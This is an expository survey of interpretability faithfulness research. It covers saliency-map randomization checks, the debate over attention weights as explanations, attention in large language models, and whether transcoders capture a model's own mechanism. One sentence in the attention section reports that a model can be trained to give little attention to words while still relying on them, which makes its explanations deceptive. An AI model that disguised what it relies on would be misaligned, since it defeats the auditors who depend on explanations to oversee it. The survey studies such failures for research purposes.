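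The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed the test because they changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change on any architecture or dataset. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with completely random weights. A doctor studying the map would therefore have learned nothing specific to the trained network.

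Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. After several blocks of weights were randomized, its map still showed a bird and the unsigned similarity stayed high, but the signed rank correlation had fallen to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The bird remains visible because the image is a factor in the product, and multiplying it by random numbers still leaves a recognizable outline.

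The second test trains networks on images whose labels have been shuffled. These networks memorized more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Any map that explains how a network connects images with their correct labels should therefore change when the labels are shuffled. The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed, and so did the Guided Backpropagation map, visibly. But the Guided Backpropagation map still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten zero, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone judging by eye could easily accept it.

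The methods that failed also produced the maps that looked most like an edge detector's output. Such edges can appear even with a very simple network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image and adds up the positive responses. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby responses are positive. That pattern is the same throughout a flat patch of sky but changes along the outline of a wing, so the map shows the outline whether the filter's weights are trained or random.

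### Why Guided Backpropagation keeps its picture

Nie and colleagues proved that, in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Each filter w is applied to a small patch y of the image, and its unit is active only if w · y > 0. If y points north, the active filters point anywhere from west through north to east. Guided Backpropagation adds the active filters together with only positive weights, because it discards negative gradients. Their eastward and westward parts cancel out, so the sum points north, like y. Combining these sums across all patches reconstructs the image.

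An ordinary gradient combines the same filters with positive and negative weights. In a random network these cancel on average, which leaves noise.

Small filters are essential to the effect, because a short vector takes fewer random samples to recover. In theory, keeping the error below 0.1 takes at most about a thousand filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. A network without local filters did worse with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional one did with 64 filters.

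Trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as plain background, so Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the image. The object then stands out, which makes the map look more like an explanation. But the map stayed almost the same when Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized the layers above them, which turn visual patterns into a prediction.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) identifies a different reason for failure in methods that replace the gradient with a custom relevance score. One such method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer according to their contributions. A common version counts only positive contributions, so each layer acts as a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying many such matrices pushes all possible results towards a single direction.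 The upper layers can then change only the length of the result, and the usual rescaling of the map removes that difference. For one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

DeepLIFT was the only modified method Sixt and colleagues tested that was sensitive to the upper layers. It compares the image with a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as they are passed back through the network. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT lost its sensitivity to the upper layers too, which is good evidence for their account.

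*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is more favourable to these methods. It argues that the maps represent the input information used in a decision, and that people misread them as scores for individual pixels. If so, a map could correctly show what information reached the upper layers without explaining why those layers led to the output "heron" rather than "stork".

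### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network should highlight it, and a random network that responds to ink will highlight it too. The two maps could then match even if the method depended entirely on the model. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over several tasks t:

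Λ(x) = Σₜ [E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random one, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. If Λ(x) is far from zero, the model affects the map.

They then built tasks in which the right map should look different from a random network's. In one, each picture combined photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the first group, so a trained network had to use the espresso and ignore the baboon. The gradient map and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted the espresso and the baboon for a random one. So Guided Backpropagation can reveal something about a model, at least when training changes which patches its filters let through. The experiments don't justify trusting the X-ray map, but they are evidence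 against rejecting the method for every purpose.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures similarity. For patches A and B from two maps, one factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score, which the test treats as ideal. The original study's own calibration shows the problem, since it found an average SSIM of 0.00027 between gradient maps and random noise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the gradient map may have done well partly because it is messy.

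Their other objection concerns the order of randomization, which starts from the top and so leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong signals also tend to stay strong as they pass through randomized layers. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a randomized unit, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any in the other. By a theorem in the paper, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3 per cent.

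Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little too.

They also compared the ranking with an occlusion test, which replaces the most highly marked regions with blurred copies and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient map. This counts in their favour, but less than it seems to, because most ImageNet photographs show a single central object, and a map that traces the object might mark important pixels without depending on how the network uses them. The confound that Yona and Greenfeld found in the randomization test could therefore affect the occlusion test too.

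### An attempted repair

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revises the test in two ways. The first version randomizes from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image to reduce the effect of noise in the map. Gradient-based methods did worse under this version, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

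The second version doesn't compare the maps with each other at all. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original map, ê is the map after randomization, and ξ is the entropy of the map's values, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over their range. The idea is that a random network has less to explain, so its map should be closer to noise. Guided Backpropagation ranked higher on this test than the gradient methods that had originally outperformed it.

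Nie and colleagues' results suggest a less favorable explanation for the reversal. Guided Backpropagation reproduces every fine detail of the photograph in a random network but omits some in a trained one. The randomized map may have higher entropy because it contains more of the picture, and a method could score well this way while still copying its input.

Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test's results stay steady under trivial noise and respond to serious disruption. The original and revised versions all had average scores between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The revised versions usually did better, but not always significantly. Every method's explanations changed to some degree when the network did, so all the methods, including Guided Backpropagation, passed if any change counts as a pass.

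### What passing and failing prove

Passing the weight test shows only that the weights affect the map in some way. An explainer could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and print the resulting speckle. Changing one weight would change the entire picture, so the explainer would do very well on any version of the test that rewards dissimilarity. It would also give the same result every time on the same network, but nobody could learn from it what the network does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist for attribution methods, calls both the weight test and the label test necessary but not sufficient.

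Failing a randomization test can prove more than passing one. If a network's computation changes in a way that matters to the user and the map stays the same, the map contains no information about that change. This is why the edge marker from the bird example can't be defended as an explanation. But the tester first has to show that the computation changed and that a correct map would look different for the new network. Randomizing three layers above a trained feature extractor may not meet either condition. Randomizing the whole network meets the first, and using tasks like the espresso and baboon pairs meets the second.

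Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomization affects the saliency maps, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, because rankings reverse when the tester changes the order in which layers are randomized or the measure of similarity.

### Maps that change too easily

Other researchers had worried about the opposite fault, that a saliency map might change when the model does not. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cites among attacks on saliency methods, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou changed images too slightly for people to notice. The network still predicted the same class, but its saliency map changed drastically. Someone who relied on the map would have thought the network had found a new reason for the same answer.

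Preferring maps that resist such changes is risky, as an experiment with Guided Backpropagation shows. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same, even though the decision it was meant to explain had changed. Judged by max-sensitivity, Guided Backpropagation would look like the better method because its map changed less.

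The two experiments need different standards. A stable map is suspect when a tiny change to the input flips the decision, but if the prediction stays the same, it is harder to judge a map that changes, because a network can reach the same class through a different computation. The gradient map may also change because the network's own response does. Subhash and colleagues allow for this in a faithful explanation, but the map may still poorly explain why the network classified the image as a panda.

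### Checks on current vision models

Developers of new saliency methods still run the weight test, and several have applied it to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Their results confirm that the outcome depends heavily on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a transformer with a built-in explanation. After full randomization, the top tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 10.9 per cent, against 10 per cent expected by chance, but the cosine similarity between the two explanations was 0.963, which suggests a clear failure. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps with no negative values. For example, if two patches score 5 and 6 in one map and 6 and 5 in another, their order is reversed but the similarity is still about 0.98. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025)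 likewise found that ordinary correlation made randomized maps look more similar than rank correlation did.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the test for its original purpose. The method selects pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output, and its masks can resemble an edge detector's output. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the masks for trained and fully randomized networks had a correlation of 0.278, and the regions they selected shared only about 4 per cent of their combined area. The resemblance to edges therefore did not mean that the masks were independent of the network's weights.

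*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, one of its methods, by randomizing the last three layers of VGG16, an older convolutional network. The maps barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 before and after. This shows that they depend little on those three layers, but not whether they depend on the rest. The paper acknowledges Binder and colleagues' criticism of randomizing layers from the top down.

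Researchers also disagree about how much of the network to randomize. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomizes layers from the top down, while *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) picks ten layers at random. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) runs the test in both directions, and its maps lose their structure after the first randomized layer either way, which answers the objection about order. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) still lists the test as a measure of fidelity. New explanation methods are now usually expected to pass the test, but scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

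Researchers have applied the same reasoning beyond saliency maps, in the comparison of BERT with randomized copies and in work on sparse autoencoders. Kumar and Ahuja's *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* uses it to test measures of faithfulness, by randomizing the explanation instead of the model. The explanations it studies list the visual concepts behind a prediction and the importance of each. A sound measure should give worse scores as the concepts and their importances become more random. One earlier measure gave a perfect score even when the importances were random. Another, which is based on recovering the model's top class from the explanation, succeeded 9 per cent of the time with a perfect explanation and 97.6 per cent with a completely random one. That measure trains a small network to rebuild the model's activations from the concepts, and such a network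 can probably extract the answer from random concepts too.

When an explanation makes claims in words, researchers can test each claim by changing the model's input. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, cite the saliency checks as a reason why language models should not trust and repeat the output of explanation tools. Their system drafts an explanation of a game-playing program, edits the state of the game and runs the program to see whether each claim holds. They scored an explanation by how often it led to correct predictions of the program's next action in altered situations. Checking the claims raised that score from 0.17 to 0.46. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft, without checking the claims, gave 0.18. The unchecked explanations scored 0.99 for fluency, slightly higher than the checked ones.

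## Attention weights and the argument from alternative explanations

Some saliency methods depend very little on the trained network they are meant to explain. Attention weights seem safer because the model computes them and uses them to reach its answer. The best-known argument against treating them as an explanation is that a model often gives the same answer under very different attention weights. Researchers still disagree about whether a second explanation that fits the output discredits the first. The same question arises for circuits and for sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds.

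### One output from two sets of weights

The argument began with text classifiers much simpler than today's language models. In these, an encoder turns each word t into a vector hₜ, its hidden state. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight αₜ, and the output layer works on the weighted sum:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

For a film review, ŷ is the probability that the review is positive, θ is a vector of trained numbers, and σ turns any number into a probability. Each hidden state therefore has a score, θ · hₜ, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these scores. Suppose a classifier reads "the film was dull", with these invented numbers:

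| | the | film | was | dull | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of hidden state | 0 | −2 | −4 | −3 | |
| First weighting | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.9 |
| Second weighting | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −2.9 |

Both weightings give a probability of about 5 per cent that the review is positive. Someone looking at the first would attribute the prediction to "dull", and someone looking at the second would attribute it to "was". The strong score for "was" is plausible because many of these classifiers used a BiLSTM. This encoder reads the text in both directions, so the hidden state at "was" can reflect the word that follows it.

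Alternatives like this are easy to find because the four weights have to meet only two conditions, summing to one and giving the right average, which leaves two free choices. A review of 179 words, the average length in the IMDb collection of film reviews, leaves 177 free choices.

### Jain and Wallace's case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models on seven classification tasks, using texts such as film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models on several question-answering tasks and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

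Jain and Wallace compared attention with the gradient and with a leave-one-out measure, which is the change in the output when a word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. With a BiLSTM, the average correlation between attention and the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and the predicted class. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that the BiLSTM lowers the correlation because every hidden state can reflect every word, while a heat map assigns each weight to a single word.

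Irrelevant words could have added noise to these rankings and lowered the correlations. But the gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, so noise is unlikely to be the only cause.

Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the output barely moved, even when the model had put a large weight on one word. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing the output much, using one measure of distance for outputs and another for weights:

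TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ m), with m = (α₁ + α₂) / 2

The total variation distance (TVD) between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across the possible answers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two attention weightings p and q is the average of KL(p ‖ m) and KL(q ‖ m), where m is the average of p and q, and KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p log(p/m) over all positions. JSD is 0 for identical weightings and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no position has weight in both. The two weightings of "the film was dull" have a JSD of about 0.28, and their predictions have a TVD of 0.

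The search allowed the model's output to change by a TVD of at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. It often found attention weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. In one scathing review, the model's attention fell on "waste", but the search could move it to "was" without changing the predicted probability of 0.01.

The main exception was detecting diabetes from discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and very different weights that preserved the output were hard to find. Jain and Wallace think a few words determine the prediction in these cases, so moving attention to other words would change it.

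### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard. They ignored the original words and asked only whether attention correctly ranks the hidden states that enter the attention layer. To test this, they set a weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and ran the output layer again.

Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, as it should if the weights reflect importance. But for the main model, between 84 and 90 per cent of the documents in each of four datasets kept their predicted class whichever weight was removed. This may be because the evidence is spread across the document, since any of several sentences can show that a question is about sport.

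Serrano and Smith therefore removed attention weights from largest to smallest until the predicted class changed. They compared this with removing weights in order of gradient, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In models without such an encoder, the class changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

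This evidence doesn't depend on alternative weightings, but it points to the same cause as Jain and Wallace's correlations. Attention is a reasonable guide to which words matter when each hidden state represents one word, but a poor guide after an encoder has mixed information from across the text into each state.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas in a real model the attention layer computes them from the hidden states, and training adjusts both together. Nobody had shown that any model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTM classifiers.

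**Uniform weights.** They trained models that had to give every hidden state the same weight. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task, and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. They dropped the two news tasks from the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

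They trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much attention normally varies. It varied little on short film reviews but a lot for patients without diabetes, so they found the extreme alternatives for those patients less impressive. The drawback of this defence is that if ordinary training produces different weights for the same patient, the alternatives include real models, which Jain and Wallace's search had failed to provide.

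"Attention is not not Explanation" transferred fixed attention weights to a small, simple network that processes each word separately, and measured how well it learned the task.

**Adversarial training.** They trained a whole model to match an ordinary model's predictions while using different attention. Its loss was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the new model, b is the ordinary one, and a larger λ rewards a bigger difference in attention. On IMDb, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the ordinary model, even though its attention differed by an average JSD of 0.615. On diabetes, a JSD of 0.646 came with a fall in F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Whole models with very different attention therefore exist for some tasks, but they are harder to find than hand-set weights for one text.

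Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the adversarial models' weights in the transfer test. The F1 scores for the small network were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
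| Adversarially trained BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary BiLSTM's weights helped the small network most on three of the four tasks, and the adversarial weights clearly hurt its performance on the same three. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. That seems right, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation has to describe one particular model, and both BiLSTMs use their own weights to make predictions. The small network's results show which weights pick out useful words for the task, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe this kind of importance as independent of the model.

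### Whether the second explanation discredits the first

Wiegreffe and Pinter's more general reply is that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Whether this answers the objection depends on what a reader takes the weights to mean. For "the film was dull", a reader who sees the first weighting might conclude any of the following:

- *The hidden state at "dull" contributed most to the score.* This is true, since it supplied −2.4 of the −2.9. The second weighting cannot make it false, just as a second sorting algorithm does not falsify an accurate description of the first.
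- *The model called the review negative because it attended to "dull" and not to "was".* The second weighting refutes this, because the output would have been the same with the attention on "was".
- *The word "dull" was responsible.* Neither weighting settles this. The hidden state at "was" may itself reflect "dull", in which case both weightings pick up the same word from different positions.

The reply defends only the first conclusion, which is about hidden states. A heat map over the words of a review encourages readers to draw the third. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the verdict, but in a BiLSTM the hidden states at both positions could carry the influence of "waste". So the alternative weights do not always give a different explanation in terms of words.

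Wiegreffe and Pinter recognize the limits of their reply. They argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, a second one does no harm. But they accept that very different weights for the same prediction are a problem if the explanation is meant to show how a model gets from inputs to outputs. They say their own adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone who hopes to find one true, faithful interpretation in attention.

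A later experiment supports their view that attention weights and hidden states should be considered together. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) pushed a BiLSTM's attention far from its original pattern on IMDb. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.76 when they kept the trained parameters, but stayed at 0.90 when they trained a new model with equally different attention. They think the new model had moved information to other hidden states. If so, its attention weights are part of a different computation, and are little evidence of whether the first model's weights explained that model correctly.

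Jain and Wallace had considered that several explanations might be correct at once, in which case they would want the model to show all of them. In the earlier review that contained both "great" and "superb", for example, a reader shown only one of the words would wrongly expect the verdict to change if that word were removed.

Attention weights can also be used to deceive people about what a model relies on. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues found that a model can give little attention to words it is not supposed to use while still relying on them.

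### Attention in large language models

A large language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, each with its own weights, spread over many layers. Much of this attention goes to a token with no meaning of its own. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80 per cent went to the marker that opens the text, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

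They explain this by looking at what a head adds to the model's activations, which is the sum of each weight multiplied by a value vector. In one head of the model Gemma 7B, the opening marker had the shortest value vector. The head attended strongly to an apostrophe when one had just appeared, and otherwise to the marker, which added almost nothing. In an invented example, a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 5 contributes 1, more than twelve times the 0.08 contributed by a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1.

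The marker still has a function, which is to keep words from mixing too much. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from Gemma 7B, attention spread out, and replacing one word disturbed the activations for the rest of the text much more. A reader would not infer this function from a heat map that highlights the marker.

Attention can also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. Where the pull towards the word was strongest, the model gave the forbidden word an average attention of 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The attention weights therefore could not explain why the instruction worked on one prompt but not on another.

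Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the weights directly. They raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, by 16 to 24 per cent at a distance of five tokens. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a small Llama model, and seemed to get worse in a larger Llama model. In a fourth model, the effects were mixed and roughly cancelled out. Yet replacing or adding these kinds of tokens in the text could affect predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the tokens influence predictions through the content of their hidden states rather than the amount of attention they receive. The experiment was small, with only two seeds for each Llama model, and they did not check that attention had also risen at the longer distances where they measured its effects. Raising attention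 in all heads at once could also hide a benefit in a few of them.

Treating heads separately gives a more favourable result. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to predict how removing part of a prompt would change the probability of a model's response. They gave each head a coefficient θ and scored each part i of the prompt by

scoreᵢ = Σ over all heads of θ_head × (attention from that head to part i)

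To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of each 32 times and measured the effect. The resulting scores predicted the effects of removal on new examples about as well as methods that make many removals for every example. A plain average over heads did badly on one model, Phi-3.5-mini. When that model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, the average put most weight on a seemingly arbitrary token, while the learned scores picked out relevant ones.

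Attention therefore contains information about what influenced a response, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 64,000 removals to learn how to extract it. Their scores are faithful in the sense that they predict the effect of removing text, but they don't describe the steps by which the model used that text.

*ICE* (2026) also judged explanations by changing the input, using seven language models. It reports a win rate for each combination of model, dataset and explanation method, and calls anything below 50 per cent "anti-faithful". For one Llama model, attention's win rate ranged from 53 per cent on short film reviews to 86 per cent on a sentence-inference task. When the test deleted words, 18 of 56 combinations fell below 50 per cent, and most of these used gradients rather than attention. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2019 correlations, which used gradients as one standard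 for judging attention. On the inference task, *ICE* found no correlation between an explanation's faithfulness and how well it matched people's own explanations.

### Making attention sparse

If diffuse attention is hard to read, a natural remedy is to make the model attend to fewer positions. The usual softmax function never gives a weight of exactly zero. An alternative, sparsemax, can. It takes the raw attention scores z and returns the closest set of weights p that are nonnegative and sum to one:

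sparsemax(z) = the p that minimizes ‖p − z‖²

For raw scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.2, softmax gives weights of about 0.56, 0.34 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A related function, sparsegen, has a setting λ, and higher values of λ give more zeros. Meister and colleagues used all three functions to test whether sparser attention is a better explanation. They tested a BiLSTM and a small transformer on two sets of film reviews and one of newsgroup posts.

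They first measured how many words influence each hidden state, using an entropy score that is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if every word has equal influence. For the BiLSTM on IMDb, the score was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. Across all models and datasets, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. Attending to only a few hidden states therefore did not narrow the influence to a few words.

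Meister and colleagues next tested whether sparse attention makes the prediction depend on fewer words. Influence on the output stayed widely spread in every setting. They also conclude that it spread further as attention became sparser, but this is hard to reconcile with the correlations they report between λ and the spread of influence, which range from −0.41 to −0.94. Since a higher λ means sparser attention, negative correlations would mean that influence became more concentrated.

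Finally, they repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with other measures of importance. On IMDb, agreement between attention and the importance of words fell as λ rose. For the transformer, switching from softmax to sparsemax lowered the correlation with the gradient from 0.67 to 0.44. But for the BiLSTM on short film reviews, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.45. Agreement with the importance of *hidden states*, rather than words, rose from 0.77 to 0.98 for the BiLSTM on IMDb. This is unsurprising, because a hidden state with zero weight adds nothing to the sum.

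Sparse attention thus showed almost perfectly which of the BiLSTM's hidden states mattered, but sparsity did not reliably make attention better at showing which words mattered. Meister and colleagues call their results preliminary and note that Treviso and Martins, using a different measure, found sparsity helpful in 2020.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, had more success by making attention sparse throughout a language model. They added a gate to every attention edge in a trained model, an edge being a link through which a head passes information from one token to another. They then trained the model further to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss near the original level. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22 per cent of its edges and OLMo-7B 0.44 per cent, with only slightly higher losses.

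The retrained models were easier to analyze. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in the text, 9 heads accounted for 90 per cent of its preference for the right answer, compared with 61 before retraining. Across the tasks, circuits needed between 5 and 97 times fewer edges. A head with nothing to add can also close all its gates, which reduces the need to direct attention to the opening marker.

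The two results are compatible. In Meister and colleagues' BiLSTM, the encoder mixed information from different words before the sparse layer selected any. In a transformer, information passes between tokens only through attention, so closing gates in every layer also limits how much the hidden states mix.

However, retraining does not answer the argument from alternative explanations. Draye and colleagues also trained two small transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with sparse attention, to add two-digit numbers, and both gave correct sums. The sparse model attended to the digits it had to add and then, only if needed, to the carried digit, while the ordinary model spread information across all positions. The sparse model's clearer pattern is good evidence of how that model adds, but not of how the ordinary one does. Draye and colleagues warn against treating even sparse circuits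 as complete explanations. An auditor relying on the clearer pattern would also have to check that the retrained model is the one people use.

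## Whether a sparse explanation finds the model's own mechanism

Draye and colleagues made attention easier to interpret by retraining the model. SAEs and transcoders leave the model unchanged and describe it with a second, sparser network. This network can reconstruct activations accurately from few active latents without working the way the model does. If the model's mechanism takes three latents to describe on some input, and a different mechanism gives the same output with one, the one-latent mechanism has the lower loss.

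Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that finding the model's own mechanism matters more for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE describes what an activation contains, so if its latents are readable and rebuild the activation, it correctly describes those contents. A transcoder replaces a computation. It can have readable latents and low error on its training data but compute the output differently from the model, and then it may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Olah calls agreement between the two computations *mechanistic faithfulness*. He expects the difference between them to be limited because a transcoder replaces a single step of the model, much as two sorting programs that had to match after every step would probably be the same program.

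### A latent for one repeated input

Olah chose a network whose mechanism is beyond dispute. It takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, with two ReLU units for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

One unit passes on positive values, the other makes negative values positive, and no number affects any other. In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. When the penalty approximated the number of active latents, the transcoder recovered the network's units almost exactly.

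Olah then repeated one input until it made up 5 per cent of the data:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The network handles p like any other list. The transcoder, however, acquired a latent that adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

Here p · x is the sum of the first three numbers, and λ and b are learned constants. If λ is 1 and b is 2, the latent is active only when that sum exceeds 2. When the input is p, the sum is 3, so the latent has an activation of 1 and outputs p.

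Both mechanisms give the right answer for p, but the network's own mechanism uses three active latents, one for each 1 in the list, while the memorized answer uses only one. When p appears in 5 per cent of the data, switching to the memorized answer reduces the average number of active latents per input by 0.1. The three ordinary latents also shifted so that they no longer responded to p. Across a range of settings, the amount of memorization depended on the product of p's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

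Someone reading this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorized p. The conclusion is believable because many networks do memorize some of their training data. The mistake shows up when p changes slightly. If the first number in p rises by 0.1, the network's first output rises by 0.1 and the others stay the same, but with the constants above, the memorizing latent raises all three outputs by 0.1.

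A layer's *Jacobian* is the table of these responses, with an entry ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ for the effect of each input on each output. As a remedy, Olah added a term to the loss that penalizes the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing this in full takes a lot of compute, so he compared how the two Jacobians act on random vectors, which gives the same result on average. The memorizing latent disappeared, although the three ordinary latents stayed slightly misaligned. Olah sees two problems with the remedy. A transcoder might match the Jacobian with latents that have large weights but barely activate. A perfect match may also be the wrong target in a real model, where features share neurons, which adds small responses that belong to no mechanism. He describes all of this as preliminary. The example shows that a sparsity penalty can produce a false mechanism, but it doesn't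 show that this happens often.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of existing transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3. Nearly all of the agreement came from latents that closely copy a single MLP neuron. The remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05. Shared neurons could explain the low total, but a latent that captured a real feature spread over several neurons should still improve the match. The measure covers only small changes to the input, and they did not test larger interventions.

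Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried a simpler description, which keeps the most active neurons at each position, sets the rest to zero and applies a trained linear correction. It rebuilt the MLP's output less accurately than the transcoders did, but a model running on it made predictions closer to the original's. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems not to affect the model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders were much better at giving readable latents for specific two-word phrases, but they are unsure whether the model itself represents those phrases separately.

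### Circuits that skip a step

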